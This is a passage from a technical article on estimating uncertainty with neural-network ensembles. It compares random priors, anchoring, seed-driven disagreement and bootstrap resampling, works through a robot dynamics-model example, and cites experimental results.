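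The theory is limited to networks whose internal features barely change during training. He and colleagues did not extend it to networks that learn new features, as dynamics models usually do. Nothing in the mathematics makes $\Theta$ a better description of the world than $K$, either. The correction makes the ensemble Bayesian with respect to a prior determined by the architecture.

### In what sense the estimate is conservative

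*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek and colleagues, 2020) offers what sounds like a stronger theoretical guarantee for random priors. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) summarizes a theoretical study of such networks as showing that their uncertainty estimates are conservative and can be used to reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

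A short argument shows where such a guarantee can come from. Assume that there is no noise and that the trained prediction depends linearly on the targets, as it does in a very wide network. Let $p$ be a prior function. The trainable network has to cancel $p$ at the training inputs, and by generalizing from them it also subtracts some amount $g(x)$ at a new input. In effect, $g(x)$ is a guess at $p(x)$ based on the values of $p$ at the training inputs. The leftover $p(x)-g(x)$ is what makes members disagree. Among all such guesses, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and that error is the posterior variance. Hence

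$$\mathbb E\big[(p(x)-g(x))^2\big]\ \ge\ \text{posterior variance at }x.$$

The 0.45 in the wide-network example is above 0.36 for the same reason. The networks' starting functions come from $K$, but training uses $\Theta$ to estimate their values at the query, which is suboptimal.

The guarantee is relative to the prior that the random functions are drawn from. If those functions are much too small, the ensemble can be far too confident without violating the inequality. Noise can also cause errors. In the linear example with four noisy observations, random priors without perturbed targets gave 0.04 instead of the correct 0.2.

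### Who chooses the prior?

Adding random priors requires choosing the scale of the random functions, $\beta$. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses ensembles of 100 networks with random priors and bootstrapping, describes this scale as controlling the user's prior belief about the uncertainty, with a higher value meaning more uncertainty. This is accurate because $\beta$ affects disagreement away from the data in the same way as the initialization scale in Young's linear model.

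Osband and colleagues chose the prior's scale by trial, using a grid search to settle on $\beta=10$ for the grid-world task. On the pole task, agents with a small scale gave up early and learned to stay still, while with a large scale the prior's influence took longer to fade. This kind of tuning relies on attempting the task repeatedly and counting the rewards, so it isn't available to someone who has to decide from carpet data alone whether a robot's predictions for tile are reliable. Members with $\beta=1$ and $\beta=10$ can fit the carpet data equally well, and held-out carpet data will hardly distinguish them.

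With data from several floors, an engineer could leave out one floor at a time, train on the rest, and choose the prior's scale so that disagreement on the missing floor matches the excess error there. This method explicitly assumes that the next unfamiliar floor will be similar to the ones left out.

The best results for random priors can come from tests where the prior matches the problems. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that random priors were crucial for improving on plain ensembles at joint prediction, the task of assigning probabilities to the outcomes at several inputs together. However, it drew its prior functions from exactly the process that generated the test problems. The result therefore shows that the method can use a good prior, but not that a random network is one. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the choice of prior for Bayesian networks as under-examined.

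Starting weights can act as a prior, but they also affect how well training goes. With a separate prior function, an engineer can change the prior's scale, $\beta$, without touching the initialization of the trainable network. Osband and colleagues suggest that separating these two roles is part of the reason additive priors worked so much better than anchored weights in their experiments.

### When the network learns to cancel its prior

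In the carpet example, the trainable networks kept adding 0.5 and 1.2 on tile, so the differences between the priors remained. A trainable network might instead learn the shape of its prior function and cancel that function on tile too.

Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1 and every prior function is a straight line through the origin, $p(x)=ax$, with a different slope for each member. If the trainable network learns to subtract $ax$ on the data and continues that line beyond them, the prior also cancels at $x=10$. The members then agree there, and raising $\beta$ doesn't help because it multiplies a contribution that is already zero. This agreement is correct if the true relation is a straight line, as the prior assumes, but if the relation bends at $x=2$, all the members are wrong at $x=10$.

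By the inequality above, a wide network can't on average cancel its prior better than the prior's own predictability allows. The greater danger is therefore prior functions that are more predictable than the world, rather than a trainable network that generalizes too well, so the prior's architecture matters as much as its scale. Copying the trainable network's architecture, as *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* does, is common and convenient, but a random network's output may vary much less between carpet and tile than the robot's motion does. If the two floors differ in only one of fifty inputs, a prior function might give 0.50 on carpet and 0.53 on tile. Subtracting 0.50 on both leaves a difference of 0.03 metres, while the robot's real motion could differ by a metre. Scaling up the prior would increase the 0.03, but it would also increase disagreement at unfamiliar carpet states,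 where the members may have been right to agree.

For deep networks, the linear lemma is therefore more a motivation than a guarantee. The clearest sign is Osband and colleagues' grid task, where adding a prior function scaled but anchoring the weights did not, although the two are equivalent for a linear model. Tuning the strength of the anchoring made little difference, so the two methods can't be sampling the same posterior there.

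### Dynamics models

Pearce and colleagues tested anchoring in a dynamics model similar to PETS, on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. They added noise of variance 0.001, 0.002 or 0.005 to each next state. With the least noise, all the ensembles learned about equally well. As the noise increased, all of them got worse, but the anchored ensemble held up best over five runs. Since the advantage appeared with noisier data, anchoring may have helped by keeping the members from fitting the noise. That would explain the result without a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

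A broader comparison was less favourable. Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, used several kinds of dynamics model with the same simple planner on six control tasks, with five networks per ensemble and five seeds. Except for the single network, each model also directed exploration, by choosing some actions for their high epistemic uncertainty. Average returns on the three pendulum tasks were as follows, where numbers closer to zero are better:

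| Task | Single network | Plain ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −424.7 | −352.5 | −408.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | −279.5 | −81.5 | −290.0 |
| Inverted double pendulum | −66.2 | −48.4 | −58.5 |

The plain ensemble did best of the three on every task. Arcieri and colleagues had expected anchoring to help but concluded that it did not generally outperform even a single network. Network size probably doesn't explain the result, since all three models used the same size on the last two tasks. The anchoring penalty keeps members from fitting the data exactly, so it might have been too strong for simulators with almost no noise. The comparison is evidence against using anchoring by default, but it did not include additive prior functions, and returns don't show which model's disagreement was more accurate.

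*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, a 2020 study of planning with imperfect models, compared plain ensembles to ensembles with random priors, with and without bootstrapping. On a simple regression problem, a plain ensemble of large enough networks had a large variance outside the training data, as did the other methods. In Osband and colleagues' experiment with eleven data points, by contrast, a plain ensemble had almost no variance there.

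The training targets may account for part of the difference. Ten of the eleven points had a target of zero, and small networks can fit those ten by predicting zero everywhere. Most outputs of a dynamics model, such as position and speed, change constantly in the training data, but some do not. If the robot has only driven on flat floors, its recorded change in height is always zero, and no resample of those records contains a slope. Plain and bootstrapped members could then all predict level ground at the top of a ramp. A random prior on that output would at least give them a source of disagreement.

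## Initialization, data order and augmentation as sources of disagreement

Ensemble members differ even without random priors, because ordinary training involves random choices, mainly initialization and data order. Image classifiers usually also train on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image, which is known as augmentation. Graphics processors (GPUs) add a little more randomness, because they can sum the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which can change the rounding.

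The source of the disagreement affects what it measures. If most of it came from initialization, that would support treating the starting weights as an accidental prior, but this interpretation would be harder to defend if rounding errors produced just as much disagreement.

### Isolating one source

To isolate the effect of initialization, data order or augmentation, experimenters give each its own random seed. They train many networks with all but one seed fixed, measure how often pairs of networks predict different labels, and compare that rate with the rate when all the seeds vary. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add up, and three equal sources would each produce a third of the total variance.

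GPU rounding can vary between runs, and a seed doesn't control this variation, so the experimenter has to switch it off. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained with the same initialization and the same batches still made different predictions on GPUs, but identical ones on Google's TPUs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that CPU runs could be made to agree completely, while the weights of supposedly identical GPU runs diverged within 100 steps.

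### Conflicting results

In 2019, Fort and colleagues found that initialization contributed more to disagreement than data order did, although data order had a larger effect at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* likewise reports that fixing the data order did not reduce disagreement unless the initialization was fixed too. But *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the effect of data order as surprisingly important.

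Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that each source of randomness produced almost the same amount of disagreement. They trained 100 networks per condition on CIFAR-10, each for 500 epochs (passes over the data). Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only initialization varied, 10.6% when only data order did, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for GPU rounding. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%. For a small language model, disagreement was about 17.3% in every condition.

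The length of training explains part of the conflict. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 4,000 networks per condition on CIFAR-10 and measured how much their test accuracy varied. After one epoch, varying a single source gave 60% to 75% of the variance produced by varying initialization, order and augmentation together, so the effects of the sources were only partly additive. With 32 epochs or more, any single source gave about the full variance. At 64 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only initialization varied and 0.160 when all three did.

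Variation in accuracy is not the same as disagreement, because two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. However, Jordan also found that a fully trained network's error on one image is almost independent of its errors on others. In that case, the variance of accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong. Each term is largest when half the networks are right and half are wrong, so the sum does measure disagreement about individual images. At 64 epochs, this formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. At 4 epochs, it predicted 0.22 and the observed value was 0.56, because some networks were simply better than others. The one-epoch result may therefore partly concern the overall quality of the networks.

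Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, also varied the training data, giving the two networks in a pair either the same examples or disjoint sets. The table shows averages over 100 networks per condition, each trained on 10,000 examples.

| What differs within a pair | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
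|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initialization | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initialization only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Initialization and data order had nearly the same effect. Changing the initialization as well as the data added nothing.

The table also shows why dividing disagreement into shares is misleading. Changing only the initialization or the order produces about 85% of the disagreement that comes from changing the data, but changing only the data produces all of it. Jain and Bates's split counts such joint effects of data and seed as seed variation. Bootstrap samples overlap, so they would have a smaller effect than the separate datasets in the table. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that sources of randomness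 interact non-additively and that controlling only one does little to reduce the overall variation.

### How small differences grow

These results make sense if training amplifies small differences until they reach a limit. A robot model with one weight $w$ shows how this could work. Suppose it predicts a move of $w^2$ metres on carpet and $1.5+0.5w$ metres on tile, and the recorded move on carpet is 1 metre. Both $w=1$ and $w=-1$ fit the carpet data perfectly, but they predict 2.0 and 1.0 metres on tile. If the loss is $(w^2-1)^2/4$ and the learning rate is 0.1, each training step is

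$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(w-w^3).$$

When $w$ is near zero, its cube is negligible and each step multiplies $w$ by about 1.1. A member that starts at 0.001 therefore ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. This difference of 0.002 in the starting weight becomes a difference of a metre on tile. Members that start at 0.1 and −0.1 also end at 1 and −1, so a starting difference a hundred times larger produces no more disagreement.

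A larger initial difference does produce disagreement sooner. After 50 steps, the member that started at 0.1 has almost reached 1, while the one that started at 0.001 has only reached about 0.12. After 150 steps, both are at 1. The size of the initial difference therefore matters in short training, but in long training any difference is enough. This could also explain why initialization was dominant for Fort and colleagues, who, according to Jordan, used a learning rate below the best one. Smaller steps amplify differences more slowly, which favours the source with the largest initial difference.

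Real networks are sensitive to tiny changes too. Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice with the same random choices but changed one weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy. When they repeated this with many networks, changing a different weight each time, the final networks varied roughly as much as networks with different seeds.

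Jordan repeated the test with one random weight multiplied by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, pairs of networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. With short training, the figures were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect to changing one weight.

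Jiang and colleagues considered a narrower explanation, that the first training steps might determine where training ends. Two different orders of the same data begin with different examples, so these steps resemble training on two separate datasets. They rejected this explanation because networks that see the same examples in the same order, but start from different weights, disagree just as much. Amplification avoids this objection because it can act on an initial gap from any cause.

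### When runs separate

If early differences decide the outcome, the same change should matter less later in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this by training a network up to a chosen time, copying it and slightly changing one copy. Both copies then trained on identical batches, with no other randomness. Afterwards, they measured the loss barrier between the two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, which is the largest value of

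$$\ell\big(a\theta+(1-a)\theta'\big)-a\,\ell(\theta)-(1-a)\,\ell(\theta')$$

for $a$ between 0 and 1, where $\ell$ is the training loss. It shows how far the loss rises above its expected level on the straight line between the networks. In the one-weight model, the solutions at 1 and −1 have zero loss, but the loss is 0.25 halfway between them, so the barrier is 0.25.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a barrier, but changing it later did not. Networks were more stable if they were wider or shallower, or if their learning rate rose more gradually at the start, but they remained sensitive near initialization. The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, so the one-weight model is too simple to describe how quickly they separate.

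Jordan found the same tendency in the predictions, with later changes producing less disagreement. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then introduced randomness. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start, and the variation fell only gradually as they delayed the randomness further. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the early phase determines everything.

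Their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single small change. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because in earlier experiments that Kwok and colleagues describe, even continuing randomness stopped producing barriers after an early period. Networks with no barrier between them can probably still disagree about individual images, as the checkpoints from a single run did in Fort and colleagues' comparison. The early phase may therefore determine which region of good solutions training reaches, while later randomness still affects many of the predictions.

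### Instability and missing data

If changing one weight by a thousandth produces as much disagreement as a new seed, the amount of disagreement depends on how unstable training is, not on how much randomness went into it. A linear classifier shows that instability is different from ignorance. Jordan trained a regularized linear model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. The networks were trained on the same images, so the linear model had no more information than they did. Its runs agreed because its loss has only one minimum, which every run reached.

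Jordan lowered accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training images or by removing augmentation. The networks trained without augmentation varied 3.5 times as much in accuracy as those trained on fewer images. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for the networks trained on fewer images. So two ensembles can have equally accurate members and very different disagreement. The training procedure is only part of the cause, because augmentation also supplies information, such as the fact that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat.

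But instability doesn't explain why members disagree about some inputs more than others. In the one-weight model, the members agree exactly on carpet and their predictions on tile have a variance of 0.25, whether the initial difference came from initialization, data order or rounding. Training has to be unstable for the members to separate, but the carpet data prevent the separation from affecting predictions on carpet.

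Image classifiers also disagree much more about some inputs than others. Jordan trained 60,000 networks with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but only 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly, and only 60.7% classified another correctly. All the networks were trained with the same unstable procedure, so how much they disagree about an image must depend on the image and on how well the training data cover it.

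The average disagreement can match the average error. Jiang and colleagues found that pairs of networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 examples disagreed on about 30% of test images, and a single network was wrong on about 34%. They prove that the two rates are equal if the votes of a large ensemble are calibrated. With two classes, if a share $q$ of the networks put an image in class A, two random networks disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of all such images belong to class A. A random network is wrong about those with probability $1-q$ and about the rest with probability $q$, so its error rate on these images is also $2q(1-q)$.

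Jiang and colleagues leave open why the votes should be calibrated. The equality between disagreement and error holds only on average, since some images have more disagreement than error and others less. Still, it is evidence that disagreement contains information about what the networks have failed to learn, at least for images like those in training. What first makes the networks differ seems to matter little for this. Neither result shows that the disagreement has the right scale, which still depends on how often training ends at each solution.

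So combining several sources of randomness in an ensemble helps little once training is long enough for one of them to have its full effect. But these experiments all used classifiers or language models. Initialization might still matter more than data order for a dynamics model that trains only briefly after each batch of new experience.

### Members that share a pretrained start

Many ensembles now consist of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. The copies start from the same weights, except in any newly added layers, so they differ mainly because of data order, augmentation and the initialization of those layers. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it in language models. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuned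 networks generally ended in the same low-loss region, and a 2023 study in which fine-tuned language models did not.

Copies of a model can be similar in quality and still disagree on many examples. Jordan fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but real differences in quality had a standard deviation of only 0.21. With 1,725 test examples and two possible answers, the remaining variance implies that two copies disagreed on roughly a fifth of the examples.

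For the larger version, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 2.24 points, and almost all of it reflected real differences in quality. Two runs could differ by more than 15 points. An ensemble that includes a bad run will show high disagreement because training went wrong, even on examples that the data cover well.

The greater danger is an error that all the networks inherit from shared pretrained weights. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on photographs of seven kinds of object, then tested them on new photographs and other kinds of picture. On new photographs, the error was 2.5% and the disagreement 3.2%. On cartoons, the networks were wrong 67% of the time but disagreed only 21% of the time. Networks trained on the photographs from random starting weights had a similar error on cartoons, 73%, but disagreed 44% of the time. Starting from the same pretrained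 weights apparently halved the disagreement while reducing the error only slightly.

Pretraining didn't have this effect everywhere. On sketches, both kinds of network were wrong more than 70% of the time and disagreed about a quarter of the time. When networks trained on cartoons were tested on photographs, the pretrained ones had 13.6% error and 13.3% disagreement, while the randomly initialized ones had 60% and 41%. Pretraining brought disagreement closer to error in most of the comparisons between different kinds of picture.

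The same could happen with five dynamics models fine-tuned from one network pretrained on data from many other robots, because fine-tuning on carpet data might barely change any model's inherited prediction for tile. Kwok and colleagues suggest perturbing the weights during fine-tuning to make ensembles more diverse, since a large enough perturbation separates even stable networks. That would restore some disagreement, but choosing the size of the perturbation from carpet data would be as hard as choosing the scale of a random prior.

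## Bootstrap resampling or random initialization in dynamics-model ensembles

Initialization, data order and rounding errors make ensemble members differ, but they contain no information about what data the robot has collected. Bootstrap resampling is the only common source of disagreement that depends directly on how many observations support a prediction, but it also means that no member trains on all the data.

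### A transition recorded once

Suppose the robot has made 10,000 moves on carpet but has passed one spot only once, where it moved 0.4 metres instead of the usual 1.0. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given transition with probability 0.37, so on average 1.8 of five members are trained without this one. The chance that all five are is 0.7%. Members trained on it can learn to predict 0.4, while the others will probably predict about 1.0, as they do elsewhere. If two members were trained without it, the average prediction is 0.64 metres and the variance between members is 0.086.

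If the members differ only by seed, all five train on the transition. After enough training to fit it, they may all predict 0.4, and their agreement does not show that the prediction is based on a single observation.

With resampling, the disagreement fades as the robot returns to the spot:

| Times recorded | Members that miss every record, on average | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
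| 1 | 1.84 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3% |

If the outcomes at the spot vary, resampling also changes the weight each one gets. When a member predicts the average of a large number $k$ of recorded outcomes with variance $s^2$, the variance between members is about $s^2/k$. This is the usual estimate of how much the average would vary if the robot collected new sets of outcomes.

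However, the probability of 0.37 comes from the resampling scheme, not the robot. In a large ensemble, 63% of the members would predict 0.4 and 37% would predict 1.0, a variance of 0.084. This is the right amount of disagreement if there is also a 37% chance that the short move was a fluke and the robot normally moves 1.0 metre there. In a simulator without randomness, that chance is zero, and one observation is enough to show that the robot moves 0.4 metres there. The ensemble's average is still 0.62, an error of 0.22 metres, only because some members never saw that observation.

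### What resampling costs

Two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the dataset, since $0.632^2\approx0.40$. Another 46.5% of the transitions appear in only one of the two samples, and 13.5% appear in neither. Five samples together cover 99.3% of the data, but each network trains on only about 63.2% of it.

Resampling loses more information when the network has to average out noise. The number of copies of a transition in a sample has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, so an average over $N$ resampled outcomes has a noise variance of about $2\sigma^2/N$ instead of $\sigma^2/N$. Averaging over 10,000 resampled transitions therefore reduces noise about as much as averaging over 5,000 fresh ones.

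Lakshminarayanan and colleagues decided against the bootstrap. They found that random initialization and shuffling were enough for good performance and that resampling made performance worse. They still considered the bootstrap a good choice for models whose loss has a single minimum.

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured the loss on image classifiers. They used four networks per ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet, and ran each experiment three times. In the ensembles that used only resampling, all members started from the same weights.

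| Accuracy (%) | Single network | Different starting weights | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Adding bootstrap resampling to random initialization lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. In one case, an ensemble that used only resampling was almost four points less accurate than a single network trained on all the images.

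Lee and colleagues then trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the training set, with no duplicates. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with resampling, so the main cause was the missing images rather than the repeated ones. On CIFAR-10, at least one member was right 89.9% of the time, whether the members differed by starting weights or by resampling. In the other three experiments, this figure was one to six points lower with resampling. Resampled members varied more, but this did not make the ensemble more likely to contain a correct answer.

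Newer networks also lose accuracy with resampling. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, drew ensembles from pools of 10 to 50 networks, and resampling lowered accuracy in all seven combinations of network and dataset, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The largest losses were on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The smallest was on film reviews, where the comparison favored resampling more because the ordinary members gave up 20% of their training data to decide when to stop training, while the resampled members could use the reviews left out of their samples.

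Resampling may hurt because it leaves out some of the data, but that doesn't explain the lack of any benefit once the loss is accounted for. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrap ensembles had no advantage over simpler baselines even after adjusting for the share of unique examples. A likely reason is that varying the random seed alone already produces most of the available disagreement, as the experiments of Jain and Bates and of Jiménez and colleagues suggest.

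### Noise that varies between inputs

Most of this evidence is about accuracy, not the uncertainty that resampling is meant to capture. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and data with little noise, and scored predictions one at a time.

Scoring predictions one at a time can hide disagreement completely. If half of an ensemble's members give a 0.9 probability of a left drift on tile and the other half give 0.1, the ensemble predicts 0.5 for one trial, just as it would if every member gave 0.5. For two trials on the same tile, the split ensemble gives a 41% chance of two left drifts, while the unanimous one gives 25%. A planner that follows one member through a whole simulated rollout relies on joint predictions like these.

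Dwaracherla and colleagues asked whether resampling improves joint predictions in ensembles that already have random priors. The linear model from the discussion of anchoring shows why it might. An anchor variance of 5 gave the right spread for a weight with four observations, but one with 99 observations needs an anchor variance of 100. With an anchor variance of 5, its variance between members is 0.0005 instead of 0.01. Perturbing the data automatically adds the right amount of variance for each weight.

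For linear regression, they prove that an ensemble with random priors alone, even if its average is exactly right, has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior of at least

$$\frac12\sum_i \ln\!\left(\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations, $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$ of the input space, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average ratio. The ratio is low where outcomes are noisy or where the inputs vary little. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal. For 100 observations and two directions with ratios of 1 and 0.01, the bound is about 1.3 nats.

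Their experiments with neural networks broadly agree with this. On synthetic classification problems, resampling did not help once they had tuned the other settings for each problem separately. When they used the same settings for every problem, the ensemble with both resampling and priors did best. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, resampling did not improve ensembles of ten, and training each member on only half the images made predictions worse.

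They then made the noise uneven by giving wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Leaving out 10% or 25% of the images for each member now clearly improved joint predictions, and leaving out 10% also improved single predictions. The random priors had almost no effect in this test, so the improvement was effectively over a plain ensemble. A robot's data may well have uneven noise too, because its motion is much harder to predict when its wheels slip.

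### Reweighting instead of leaving out

The softer bootstrap that Jain and Bates used keeps every example and gives it a random Dirichlet weight. Member $m$ minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i w_{i,m}\,\ell\big(f_m(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the weights $w_{i,m}$ are random, positive and average 1.

For averaging out noise, each member still has the equivalent of only half the dataset, but no transition disappears.

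Reweighting also weakens the main argument for resampling, because a network that can fit all its training data exactly will do so for any positive weights. Every member would eventually learn to predict 0.4 at the spot the robot visited once, as it would if the members differed only by seed. Only about one member in ten gives that transition less than a tenth of the average weight, and even those members might learn it with enough training. Soft weights should therefore matter most when noise, regularization or short training prevents an exact fit.

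*Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho et al., 2020) trains one network to replace a whole bootstrap ensemble. Random weights determine how much each example counts in training and also multiply the features that enter the last layer. After training, each new draw of weights produces another prediction. In a simulated regression, the method's 95% confidence bands contained the true function almost 95% of the time, comparable to bands from 1,000 separately bootstrapped networks. For dropout, the figure sometimes fell below 70%. Resampling can therefore get the size of the uncertainty right, at least in a simple problem with a very large ensemble.

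On rotated images of handwritten digits, averaging five of the method's predictions gave an error of 15.0%, compared with 19.7% for five networks trained on ordinary bootstrap samples. But a single prediction was already 4.6 points better than a single bootstrapped network, so the gain did not come from a better mixture of members. It may come from keeping all the examples, but the method also redraws the weights in every epoch and shares one set of features, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

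Another way to keep all the transitions is to add random noise to the recorded next states, as is usually done with random priors. The noise has to match the actual randomness in the outcomes, so in a nearly deterministic simulator it produces almost no disagreement.

### What dynamics-model methods do

PETS trains each ensemble member on its own bootstrap sample. Chua and colleagues compared models with different numbers of networks and different kinds of output, but this comparison can't separate the effect of resampling from that of different seeds.

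MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) learns to act from recorded data without collecting more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) support its use of an ensemble by citing results for bootstrap ensembles, including PETS. They describe MOPO's ensemble members as networks "trained independently via maximum likelihood", which would fit either bootstrap resampling or random initialization.

The choice is less important for MOPO because the method doesn't use disagreement between the members' mean predictions. If $\Sigma_i(s,a)$ is the noise covariance that member $i$ predicts for action $a$ in state $s$, MOPO replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

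$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Five members that predict moves of 0.8 to 1.2 metres, all with the same noise, incur the same penalty as five that agree exactly. Resampling can affect the penalty only through the members' noise estimates.

MOPO builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts and has no such penalty. MOPO's average score was higher on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets, although many scores varied widely between seeds. The penalty seems to help, but this is not evidence for resampling, or even for disagreement. Yu and colleagues also ran MBPO on two tasks with a single network instead of an ensemble, and this version also did surprisingly well without new data.

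Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tested resampling more directly on a physics problem. They trained ensembles of ten networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from simulated measurements of a pendulum, including its length and ten timings of its swing. They report no improvement from adding resampling but give no figures for the comparison. The networks had 90,000 training examples of a relationship that fits in one short formula, so losing 37% of them should hardly matter, and neither should the data uncertainty that resampling is meant to reveal. This setting is very different from that of a robot with a few hundred transitions, and the networks weren't predicting a next state.

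### Resampling transitions or whole trajectories

The ordinary bootstrap treats observations as independent, but consecutive transitions in a trajectory are often nearly identical. If the robot records 50 transitions during its only pass over the unusual spot, each member's resample omits about 18 of them. The chance that it omits all 50 is $e^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{22}$. Every member therefore trains on data from the spot, and the resampled members may disagree as little there as members that differ only by random seed.

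Resampling whole trajectories restores the link to the number of visits. If the data consist of 20 drives and each member draws 20 with replacement, it misses a given drive with probability $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. On average, about 1.8 of five members have no data from the spot, almost the same as for the isolated transition. Both schemes leave out over a third of the transitions, but leaving out whole drives removes much more information than leaving out scattered moments from every drive.

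How much this changes the spread depends on what stays constant within a drive. Battery charge or a damp floor might shift every move in one drive by the same amount. Let this shared shift have variance $\tau^2$ and the independent noise at each step have variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ drives of $k$ transitions each, the average move has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}.$$

With 20 drives of 50 transitions, $\tau^2=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.04$, the variance of the average is 0.00054. Resampling single transitions treats all 1,000 as independent and gives about $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/1000=0.00005$, less than a tenth of the true value. Resampling drives gives about 0.00051. A network could respond differently from a simple average, but resampling single transitions should still underestimate the variance whenever transitions from one drive share a cause.

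With very few trajectories, this form of resampling can discard much of the data. If there are only three, one member in nine trains on three copies of the same drive. A gentler version would give each drive a random weight instead of dropping some entirely. Shin and colleagues already assign one weight to each block of examples, but they do it to reduce computation, not because their examples are correlated.

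Retraining can also cancel the effect of resampling. A dynamics model usually trains again after each batch of new experience. If members keep their network weights between rounds but draw a new sample each time, a transition that a member misses in one round will probably appear in its sample in another. After five rounds, the chance that a given member has never trained on it is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, compared with 37% after one. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this by drawing each member's weight for an example once and keeping it for the whole experiment. A robot could do the same by fixing how many copies of each new drive each member gets, using a single draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives zero copies 37% of the time.

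### When the choice should matter

The image experiments show that resampling reduces accuracy and that mild resampling can improve joint predictions when noise is uneven. The conclusions about dynamics models are inferences from those results and the arithmetic above.

The choice between resampling and random initialization matters more when a robot has little data. Leaving out about a third of the data in each resample can hurt predictions, but uncertainty due to limited data is also greatest in this case. An engineer with enough compute for two ensembles could train one on all the data for predictions and another on resampled data to measure the spread. With plentiful, evenly spread data, the choice should make little difference.

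Even in a large dataset, resampling should matter at states that only one or two drives have reached. The engineer would still need something like random priors for states that no drive has reached.

Resampling flags a rare observation more reliably when the ensemble has more members. In an ensemble of five, the chance that every member has drawn a given isolated transition is 10%, and resampling then produces little or no disagreement about it. With 20 members, that chance falls to about 0.01%. Random initialization doesn't have this problem, but you can't tell how many observations there were by adding more seeds.

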